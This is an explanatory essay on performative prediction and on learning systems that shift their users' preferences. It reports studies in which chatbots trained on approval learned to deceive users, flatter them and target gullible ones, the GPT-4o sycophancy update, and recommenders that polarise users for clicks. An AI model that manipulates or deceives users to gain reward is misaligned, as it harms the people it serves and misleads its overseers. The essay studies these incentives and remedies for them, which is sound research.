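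Their theorem also uses two properties of the loss. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ as the model moves away from the best one (strong convexity), and its slope must not change faster than β as the model or the data change (smoothness). Retraining then converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β, and after k rounds:

distance to the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × starting distance

For half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the influence only has to be below 1. The video service's distance from 20 halves each round, from 20 to 10, then 5, then 2.5, as the theorem predicts.

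If the influence were 1.2 instead of 0.5, retraining would give predictions of 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and so on, growing without limit. The only stable prediction would be −50 minutes, which is meaningless.

Retraining can also fail when people respond abruptly. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the prediction θ is at most ½ and 0 if θ is higher. Predicting 0 then produces an outcome of 1, and predicting 1 produces an outcome of 0, so retraining alternates between the two predictions forever. This example comes from the 2020 paper. Schools can create a similar abrupt change when they give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that graduation rates jump at such a cutoff in Wisconsin's public schools.

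Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by using a mixture of models instead of one. They run any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, and then choose at random among the models it has produced. This mixture is approximately stable however people respond. In the example above, the service could retrain on all its past data instead of only the latest round. Its predictions would then be 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, 0.6 and so on, settling around ½ while the outcomes kept alternating. This result is strong because finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable even when one exists. But it only guarantees that the predictions fit the data they produced, so people could still dislike every outcome.

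Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, deals with strong influence differently, by assuming that outcomes have a part that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal. In one of his examples, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's prediction, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. The video service above has the same form, with a stable signal of 10 and an influence of 0.5.

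Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions, so that the service minimises the squared error plus δθ². Each retraining step then becomes:

new θ = (stable signal + influence × old θ) / (1 + δ)

With an influence of 1.2 and δ = 1, the predictions are 0, 5, 8 and 9.8, and they approach 12.5 instead of growing forever. This convergence sacrifices accuracy, because at θ = 12.5 people watch 25 minutes, twice what the service predicts. If the influence is the same for every video, the predictions are still proportional to the stable signal, so the platform at least ranks the videos by quality.

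That no longer holds when some videos respond more to promotion than others. Without the penalty, Hardt's formula for the stable prediction is the stable signal divided by (1 − influence). A video with a signal of 10 and an influence of 0.5 ends up at 20 minutes, while a worse video with a signal of 8 and an influence of 0.75 ends up at 32. A system that inferred people's preferences from these viewing times would rank the worse video higher. The viewers' preferences may not have changed, since people often watch whatever is at the top of the screen.

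### Gaining by making people easier to predict

So far the service has only reacted to the shift it causes. It could also take the shift into account when it chooses θ. Suppose that promoting news also makes people's viewing more alike, so that the variance is 100 − 2θ (for values of θ well below 50). The performative risk is then:

PR(θ) = ½ × [(10 − 0.5θ)² + 100 − 2θ]

| Prediction θ | Average viewing | Variance | Performative risk |
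|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 15 | 80 | 52.5 |
| 20 (stable) | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| 24 (optimal) | 22 | 52 | 28 |

At θ = 20 the service predicts the average exactly and has a risk of 30. At θ = 24 its prediction is 2 minutes too high, but its risk is only 28 because the higher prediction has made people more uniform, so a designer minimising performative risk would deliberately choose the less accurate prediction.

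Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts that show where the gain comes from. They take some baseline model φ, such as the one in use now, and write:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part, which they call learning, is how well the new model fits current conditions. The part in brackets, which they call steering, is how much the model lowers or raises its loss by changing those conditions. If the service moves from 20 to 24, its loss under current conditions rises from 30 to 38, but steering reduces it by 10, to 28.

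Steering isn't always bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient will develop a condition in order to prevent it. The doctor hopes this prediction will turn out to be wrong. Whether steering is bad depends on whose loss the designer is minimising. In the video example, it is the service's prediction error, which doesn't measure whether users wanted to become more alike.

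In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) pointed out that stable models can be far from optimal, and gave conditions under which a designer can minimise performative risk efficiently. In practice, minimising this risk is much harder than finding a stable model. To check for stability, the service only has to retrain on its current data and see whether the result is any better. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, there is no such simple check for optimality, because the service generally can't tell from current data how people would respond to a model it hasn't deployed. To find out, it would have to try other predictions on its users or build a model of how they respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies the problems in this field by how much the designer knows about that response.

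Recent work also shows that the damage is hard to measure. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose predictions affect both its existing users and the wider population. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while everyone else does the opposite, so the app looks accurate on the people its makers can check. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, and illustrate their results with real data on assignments to job training. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. It proves that guaranteeing this probability at a stable point is impossible once the data respond too strongly to the model.

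The distribution map cannot represent undefined preferences. D(θ) contains whatever people do or answer, so if the woman with her mother's letters answers under pressure, her answer counts like anyone else's. Making people more uniform could even hide the problem, because they might then give the same answer however they reflected on the question.

### Agents that act over time

An agent that takes a series of actions can cause distribution shift even if the world follows fixed rules. Suppose the letter company uses an agent that decides each week whether to send the woman a new letter. If the agent's policy is to send one every week, it never gets data on how she would react after a month without any. Its data cover only the situations its policy leads to, and a different policy would lead to different ones.

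*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) goes further. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that each action in each situation has a fixed reward and fixed probabilities for what happens next, but here both depend on the policy that the agent follows. Once the woman knows that a letter will come every week, she may stop opening the letters straight away, so the same action in the same situation would no longer have the same effect.

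Whether an agent is visiting new situations or changing the rules depends partly on what it keeps track of. The woman's reaction looks like a change in the rules when the agent's description of the situation leaves out what she expects. If the description included her expectations, her reaction might follow a fixed rule that the agent could plan around.

Mandal and colleagues define a stable policy as one that is best in the environment it produces, much as Perdomo and his co-authors define a stable model. Mandal's group shows that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the designer adds a regularisation term to the objective and the environment's response meets certain assumptions.

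People also take time to respond, so *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the current policy. Suppose the video service's users move only halfway towards their eventual viewing time in each round. When the service raises its prediction from 0 to 10, viewing rises from 10 to 12.5 minutes in the first round and would eventually reach 15, so a one-round trial would miss half of the shift.

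*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods all aimed for stable policies, which may be suboptimal, and seeks an algorithm that finds the optimal one. This could be good or bad for the people in the environment, because the optimal policy can include steering them when that raises the agent's reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether learning systems actually learn such strategies.

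### In distribution compared with what?

Whether a situation is "in distribution" therefore depends on what it is compared with, and the choice of reference can reverse the answer. The stable video service at θ = 20 shows no shift from its latest training data, but average viewing is double its level at θ = 0. The amount of steering also depends on the baseline. It is zero relative to the current model, but relative to θ = 0, steering has lowered the service's loss by 70.

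Training data are the easiest reference to use because the designers already have them. They are a sensible choice if the only worry is that the model will make mistakes. But a system that keeps retraining also changes its own reference. If its designers required it to stay close to its training data, it could still change people a great deal in small steps without ever breaking the rule.

Measures that start from current conditions have a similar weakness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one called performative power, which is the largest average change a firm could cause in its users' data through any one available action. It is useful for antitrust cases because an investigator can estimate a lower bound on it from an experiment, such as changing the order of search results. But it measures only changes from the present, so a firm that had already moved its users as far as it could might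 score low.

The world without the system is a better reference for finding out what the system has done. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) use something close to it. They study models trained on internet data that earlier models partly produced, and measure drift against P₀, the original distribution of human-labelled examples. Suppose two thirds of the female health workers in a set of photos are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. A classifier that always picks the more likely label will call all of them nurses. If its labels then make up half of the next dataset, the share labelled as nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labels a random two thirds of the photos as nurses would leave the share at 67%.

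Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on the drift. If each round of training adds a bias of at most δ, and people contribute m new examples for every k from the model, the model's bias never drifts more than δ × (m + k)/m from that of P₀, however long the loop runs. With equal numbers from each, the limit is 2δ. In their experiments, gender bias grew in a task of labelling what people in images are doing, and language models became more toxic and repetitive.

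Their limit assumes that people keep producing examples from P₀ whatever the models do. That is reasonable for photo labels but much less so for tastes and opinions, because people who spend years with a system's output may come to write and choose differently. If they do, nobody can collect fresh data from the world without the system, and researchers have to estimate what that world would have been like.

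In Hardt's simplest model, three successive predictions are enough to separate the service's influence from the stable signal, if nothing else changes. If the predictions were 0, 10 and 15, the second step was half the size of the first, so the influence is 0.5, the stable signal is 10 and the stable prediction is 20. But suppose a war between the two rounds raised the stable signal from 10 to 12. The predictions would then be 0, 10 and 17, and the same calculation would give an influence of 0.7 and a stable prediction of about 33, when the true values are 0.5 and 24.

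Mendler-Dünner and colleagues instead use ordinary records to look for the influence of predictions. If a model always makes the same prediction for the same kind of person, the records can't show what would have happened under a different one. Some randomness in the predictions solves this. Rounding sometimes does too, because it can give almost identical people different predictions. Either way, the records must include what the system predicted. Many datasets leave this out, and adding it seems like an easy and useful precaution.

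Even with a perfect estimate, we would have to choose what "without the system" means. Predicting 0 minutes differs from making no prediction, because the service would respond by pushing news off the screen. If the service didn't exist, people might read a newspaper or use a competitor's app. Designers of side-effect penalties face the same choice when they compare a system's effects with what would happen if it did nothing.

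Neither reference is much help in identifying undefined preferences. Suppose the letter company's system has trained on data from millions of people reading generated letters, and a dozen other companies sell the same thing. The new letters are then in distribution relative to the training data, and they would exist even without this system. But every letter that shaped the woman's feelings had her mother's phrasing and was written by her mother. The new letters have only the phrasing, so they are far outside the situations in which she formed her values, which is why she can't answer.

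A distribution shift can also leave human preferences well-defined. For example, a hospital's new scanner may produce images unlike anything in a model's training data, but the patient's wish to get well remains just as clear.

For undefined preferences, the relevant reference is the set of situations in which the person's values were formed. None of the performative prediction work above uses this reference, and it would be very hard to measure. Nobody has a record of the experiences that gave the woman her values, and her sister's experiences were different. A measure of distance would also need to specify which differences between situations count. The new letters are close to the old ones if phrasing is what matters and far from them if authorship is. She hasn't settled which of these matters, so someone who chose the measure would have partly answered that question for her.

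Distance from those situations would still be only a warning sign. Armstrong's car in a new colour is unfamiliar but raises no puzzle about values, and the migrant's gap would remain even if both countries were familiar.

The reference also changes because people keep forming values throughout their lives. After ten years of generated letters, the woman will have values that she formed partly by reading them. If the system adds those years to the reference, the effect is like retraining a model, and she may end up content with whatever the system has made normal. If it leaves them out, it ignores anything she learned during that time.

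## Do learning systems gain by changing their users? Tests on small models and chat assistants

If the video service only retrains, it stays at a prediction of 20, even though it could lower its loss by moving to 24 and making its users more alike. So a system may never learn to change its users, even when doing so would lower its loss.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built experiments around this gap. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean distribution shift that the system itself causes. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it wouldn't. The system pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

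A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away the readers who are hardest to predict. The incentive stays hidden unless something in training connects the system's recommendations with who comes back. Even then, the recommender may not act on it, because working out which articles will drive people away may be too hard.

Krueger and his co-authors want to hide such incentives because they think nobody can write a reward function that correctly values every way of influencing people. They also don't want a system that acts to keep preferences as they are, since people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

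### A game against one's past self

An obvious way to hide these incentives is to train a system to maximise only its immediate reward, since any reward from changing people comes later. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, an agent that imitates a human and places no weight on the future would never give the human a simple plan now to make them easier to imitate later.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether this kind of training really hides the incentive. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

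| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the current round's reward but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Over ten rounds that follow a cooperation, an agent that always defects scores −4 and one that always cooperates scores 0. An agent trained only for immediate reward should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperating here means giving up some reward now to put the environment in a state that yields more reward later, which isn't necessarily praiseworthy. A recommender might do the same by cultivating users who are easier to serve.

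They also built a prediction version. In each round, a system predicts two numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for one is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly 0 in the next round instead of varying. Guessing above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round but makes the next one easier to predict, much like the video service's move from 20 to 24.

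Simple learning algorithms passed both tests and almost never cooperated. The researchers then added an outer training loop called population-based training, which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many copies of a system in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly alters every copy's settings. The rewards and the inner algorithm stayed the same, but the agents now often cooperated. Larger populations and shorter intervals made cooperation more common.

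This is surprising because the outer loop scored each agent on only the last round of the interval. Suppose one agent cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%. The inner algorithm compares actions within a round, where cooperating always lowers the reward by ½, so it pushes both agents towards defecting. The outer loop compares whole agents, and the frequent cooperator tends to start the round in the better state because it has usually just cooperated. It averages −0.05 a round against −0.45 for the frequent defector, so the outer loop copies the frequent cooperator.

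Krueger and colleagues thought the effect had two causes, this correlation and the outer loop's longer time horizon, and ran a control experiment for each. To test the time horizon, they used a different outer loop that maximised the total reward over the last several rounds. Agents learned to cooperate only when the total covered more than one round.

For the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward. They gave future reward no weight. The agent couldn't observe its previous move, so it had just one estimate for defecting and one for cooperating. If its previous moves had been an even mix, the estimates would have been 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and it would have defected. But it repeated its favoured action except in the 10% of rounds when it picked at random. Most cooperative moves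 therefore followed another cooperative move and earned 0, while long runs of defection earned −½ a round. In three of five runs the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

Five runs is a small sample, but one failure refutes the idea that ignoring future reward guarantees short-sighted behaviour. The game is also simple to rebuild, and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, later shared code for replicating parts of it.

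### Moving the agents around

The remedy that Krueger and his co-authors proposed is context swapping. They run several copies of the environment and move every agent to a different copy after each round. An agent that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever agent arrives after it. If the two agents above trade places every round, their average rewards change like this:

| Agent | Stays in its own environment | Trades places every round |
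|---|---|---|
| Cooperates 90% of the time | −0.05 | −0.85 |
| Cooperates 10% of the time | −0.45 | 0.35 |

With context swapping, the outer loop copies agents that defect often. In the experiments, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of agents without an outer loop. The worst exception was a population of ten with an outer step after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

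It didn't work in a more realistic simulation. Krueger and his co-authors modelled a news site with several types of user, each with some loyalty to the site and some interest in each type of article. A small neural network, trained only to predict clicks accurately, chose the top article. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked the top article.

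Krueger and colleagues ran this 20 times with an outer loop of 20 recommenders and 20 times without one. The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. Recommenders with less than 60% accuracy caused less shift with the outer loop than without it, so only the better ones seem to have exploited the incentive.

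They don't establish why context swapping failed here. One possible reason is that the recommender can change its users without losing any accuracy. Showing people what they already like is accurate now and also strengthens that interest, so an outer loop that rewards only accuracy may still favour the recommenders that cause the most shift.

The researchers wrote the users' reactions into the simulation, so these tests can show whether a learning algorithm finds a deliberately placed incentive, but not how common such incentives are. The changes in users' interests model changed preferences but can't model undefined ones, because every simulated user has a definite probability of clicking on each article at every moment.

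The game was designed to test learning algorithms, so it's also hard to apply to a chat model that has already been trained. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the paper's authors, considers two ways to do so. If we explain the goal in a prompt, the result may depend on the wording. If we instead train the model further in the game for immediate reward only, cooperation would be more worrying than in the prompted version, but a capable model might recognise the test, since the paper is probably in its training data. A commenter added that a model might cooperate only because it was imitating a far-sighted character. The post proposes the experiment but reports no results.

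### Training a chatbot on approval

There is more evidence on what chat models learn when the reward comes from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They used the same model to play the users and rate the replies, except in one kind of conversation (advice on an action), where GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the ratings. The researchers turned especially good and bad ratings into a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, trained the chatbot to give more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the others, and repeated the process with new conversations. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

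| Situation | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | A request for a ticket, which fails because of a hidden error | To claim it had booked the ticket, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on an action | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
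| Political questions | An opinion that shows in the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

At first every simulated user rewarded these replies, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations because many people would rate a hard truth higher. So the researchers made most users independent-minded and had them reward good advice. A minority came across as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned this when the users' descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as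 something else distinguished the two groups.

This kind of behaviour is hard to detect from averages. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are susceptible, and it gives harmful advice to all 20 and to nobody else. A safety test on typical users could miss the problem. In the experiments, when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them.

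One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model trained on them. The researchers tried guiding the veto with a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also used the vetoed replies as examples of what not to do. These filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, a filter stopped the model from lying about tickets, but it learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking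 whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the therapy and political conversations, borderline replies got through the filter, and the model still learned from them to be consistently harmful.

The model's written reasoning was also a poor safeguard. When the researchers had the model reason before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included proposals to manipulate the user for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it's hard to know how much to conclude from this.

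The experiment is good evidence of a learned behaviour but weaker evidence about people, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. In the advice conversations, for example, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. They expected using real people to be costly and possibly unethical.

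The study by Williams and his co-authors is also weaker evidence about changing users than it may seem. Therapy and political conversations contained only one reply, and the simulated users began from fixed descriptions, so nothing the model said could affect the users it met later. Instead, it exploited weaknesses they already had. In the advice conversations, the model went further and made users much more likely to do something they were unsure about. Williams and his co-authors also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the model noticeably more harmful than training on short conversations did. It is still unknown whether a chatbot would learn to cultivate a user over months.

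### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem by accident in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and started withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

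The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It gave no figures for how much each change contributed. In some cases, OpenAI had also seen the model's memory of a user make the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

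Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and users who tried it in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update. It has since promised to block a release over problems like this even when A/B tests look good.

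Users may well have liked the new model, as the A/B test found, but their higher approval can't show whether the model won it by flattering them.

*When Both Sides Adapt (2026)* describes another weakness of brief tests with users. People learn what a model is good at and choose their prompts to suit it, so each version in an A/B test ends up with different prompts. Suppose a new model's success rate is 40 percentage points higher on tax questions, but users stopped asking them because the old model answered them badly. If 1% of prompts in the test are about tax, the improvement raises the overall success rate by only 0.4 points. If users discover the improvement and the share rises to 10%, the gain is 4 points. The paper is about prompts rather than preferences, but dependence on a chatbot could also take longer to develop than a short test lasts.

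The GPT-4o case shows that a commercial model trained partly on user ratings can become more sycophantic without its developer noticing before release. OpenAI didn't publish measurements of what users wanted before and after using the model, so the case doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

### Asking Claude who is right

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in real conversations. The paper lists Sharma and McCain under Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and their two co-authors under other institutions. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, a small Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, a larger one rated the rest, and they read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

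The study looked at three kinds of harm. A conversation might give someone false beliefs, lead them to value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or lead them to act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so it mainly measured the potential for each harm. For value judgements, the potential is mild if someone occasionally asks for Claude's opinion, moderate if they regularly ask things like whether they are a good person, and severe if they systematically leave moral judgements to Claude.

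Severe potential was rare. It was most common for false beliefs, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some people had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them. The researchers found no case in which a distorted value judgement had taken hold.

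That zero is weak evidence that Claude doesn't distort people's judgement, because the method can detect a distorted judgement only if the person recognises it and says so in the same conversation. Someone who has fully adopted Claude's view of their husband, for example, has no reason to complain about it.

The summaries do show how people hand such judgements over to Claude. Users asked whether they were wrong, or whether a partner's behaviour was manipulative, and Claude gave confident verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account. Users rarely pushed back. In nearly all of these conversations they had asked for a verdict, so Claude wasn't imposing its opinions on them.

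A separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, from late 2024 to late 2025, gives some support to the experiment with simulated users. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on those ratings could easily reinforce the behaviour. Their share also rose over the year, especially after May 2025, but Sharma and his co-authors can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

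The severity ratings seem reasonably reliable. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, although a one-level error can turn "moderate" into "severe". The first filter kept nearly 90% of the relevant conversations. The bigger problems are that a Claude model judged Claude's own conversations and that there was no comparison group. Some of these people might have sent the same message, or come to the same view of their partner, after talking to a friend. The study can therefore document what people do with a chatbot and what regrets they express, but it can't measure how much the chatbot changed them.

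### Would any of this detect an undefined preference?

None of these studies measured undefined preferences. The closest case in the experiments with simulated users is a person unsure whether to try smoking. But a simulated user has no values beyond its instructions and whatever the language model adds, so there is no fact about whether its values would have settled the question.

Claude's real users do have values, and some who asked for a verdict may have been in the same position as the woman deciding about letters in her mother's style. Suppose a man asks whether it was wrong to move abroad when his father was ill. He might already think it was and want reassurance. He might be able to work it out if he thought about it longer. Or his values might not determine how to weigh his father's needs against his own life. A transcript would look much the same in all three cases.

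Sharma and his co-authors call a judgement inauthentic if it doesn't reflect the person's own values, and they want assistants to help people discover what those values are. This definition fits the last case poorly. If the man's values leave the question open, a verdict from Claude can neither match nor contradict them, but it can still determine what he comes to believe about himself. The people who regretted their messages probably did have a preference that the message went against, although some may have decided this only after they saw how badly it went.

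A randomised experiment could give better evidence, at least for low-stakes choices. Researchers could first have people reflect on an unfamiliar choice in several ways and note whose answers stay the same. Each person would then talk to an assistant that favoured one option, an assistant that favoured the other, or no assistant, and reflect again a few months later. If people who had been consistent moved towards the option their assistant favoured and stayed there, the assistant probably changed their preferences. If people whose answers had varied did the same, it probably helped create a preference they didn't have before. The first round of questions is essential because by the end both groups would sound equally sure of what they wanted.

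## A recommender system penalised for shifting its users' preferences

Krueger and his co-authors tried to keep systems from learning that they can get more reward by changing users. Another approach is to predict how a system would change its users and lower the system's reward if the change looks bad. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops the most concrete version, for the programs that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. The method deals with changed preferences and assumes that every user has a definite preference about every item at every moment.

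### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes the problem that such a penalty is meant to solve. Platforms increasingly train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. If the reward is clicks, the system may learn to change a person's opinions because doing so leads to more clicks later.

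They call user tampering learnable if recommendations can change a user's hidden interests and some such change would raise the system's expected reward. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations never affected anyone's interests. In a simulation, researchers can test for this by training the system twice, once on users whose interests stay fixed, but they can't do that with real users.

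The interests are hidden because the system records only behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob both clicked the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about federal politics. Recommendations can still change these interests, which affect later clicks, so a system can learn to exploit the connection without an explicit model of what people think.

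Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation in which a recommender shows each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever this user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing ones is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

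Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. If the system shows seven right-wing articles first, those seven get fewer than one click in total, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article to 75%. The other 23 articles, all left-wing, then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

The trained system learned this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, the second quarter mostly showing them content from the other side, and the rest mostly showing them content from their own. It did the same with users who weren't in its training. Centrists couldn't become polarised in this simulation, and the system recommended what they already liked.

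A much cruder recommender, which chose the first ten articles at random and then used only the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that the system tampers even when a safer policy would do about as well. The comparison is imperfect, because about three of those ten random articles would come from the opposing side and polarise the user too. The simulated users also couldn't leave, whereas many real people would after a run of articles they hated.

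One fix is to reward the system for the clicks that a fixed model of the user's preferences predicts, whatever the user does. The system would then gain nothing by changing those preferences. But if a user became interested in politics for reasons of their own, the system would go on recommending as if they hadn't. A better fix would have to separate the changes the system causes from those that would have happened anyway.

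### Learning how preferences move

A recommender's logs contain the lists of items it showed and the items people picked. Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u, and an item's features as another list, x. The person's engagement with the item is u · x, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. They then assume a rule for how people choose:

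chance of picking x ∝ (share of x in the list shown) × e^(β × u · x)

The higher β is, the more reliably the person picks what suits them best.

A neural network takes a user's history as input and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule turns this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the actual picks, without any direct data on preferences.

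To evaluate a new recommender before release, the researchers give the network a real user's history and let the new recommender choose the next list. They sample the user's next pick from the network's prediction, add it to the history and repeat. From many such runs, they estimate where the user's preferences would end up. A second network infers a user's initial preferences from later behaviour. Because earlier recommenders have already affected existing users, the researchers use this second network to estimate how the same person would have developed under a different recommender from the start.

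### The penalty

Carroll and his co-authors list preference changes that they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and penalise the system for departing from them. They don't try to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call the natural shift, is the change that would have happened with a recommender that picked items at random. They use it to approximate how preferences would change with no recommender.

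The distance from a safe shift is:

D = the sum over time of the average of (x · u − x · u_safe)

Here x is the item the user picks, u is the user's actual preferences, and u_safe is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. The formula compares how much the user likes the item with how much they would have liked it under u_safe.

In their slides, Carroll and colleagues use the example of dry journalism and sensationalised news. Suppose one reader's preferences are as follows (the numbers are invented):

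| Reader's preferences | Dry journalism | Sensationalised news |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After a random feed | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After a feed that maximises engagement | 0.2 | 0.9 |

When she picks a sensationalised story on the third feed, her engagement is 0.9. The distance is 0.7 from her initial preferences and 0.6 from the natural shift.

Subtracting these distances from the reward amounts to rewarding the system for pleasing three versions of the user. The experiments weighted all three equally. The sensationalised story scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4. A dry article, on a feed that had left her preferences unchanged, would score 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3. The penalised system therefore scores higher with the second feed, although her engagement is lower.

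The formula counts only the items the user picks. If a feed shows her only sport, which all three versions of her like equally, the distance is zero even if she has lost all interest in news. Carroll and colleagues say other measures of distance could replace theirs.

### What the simulations found

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. The users start near 130° and gradually adopt preferences that suit the feed they expect to see. Their choices are more predictable when their preferences are near 80°, and even more predictable near 270°, so a recommender gets the most engagement from users at 270°. With a random feed, users drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved them towards 270° instead, and one trained only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

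| Recommender | Engagement | Same picks, initial preferences | Same picks, random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

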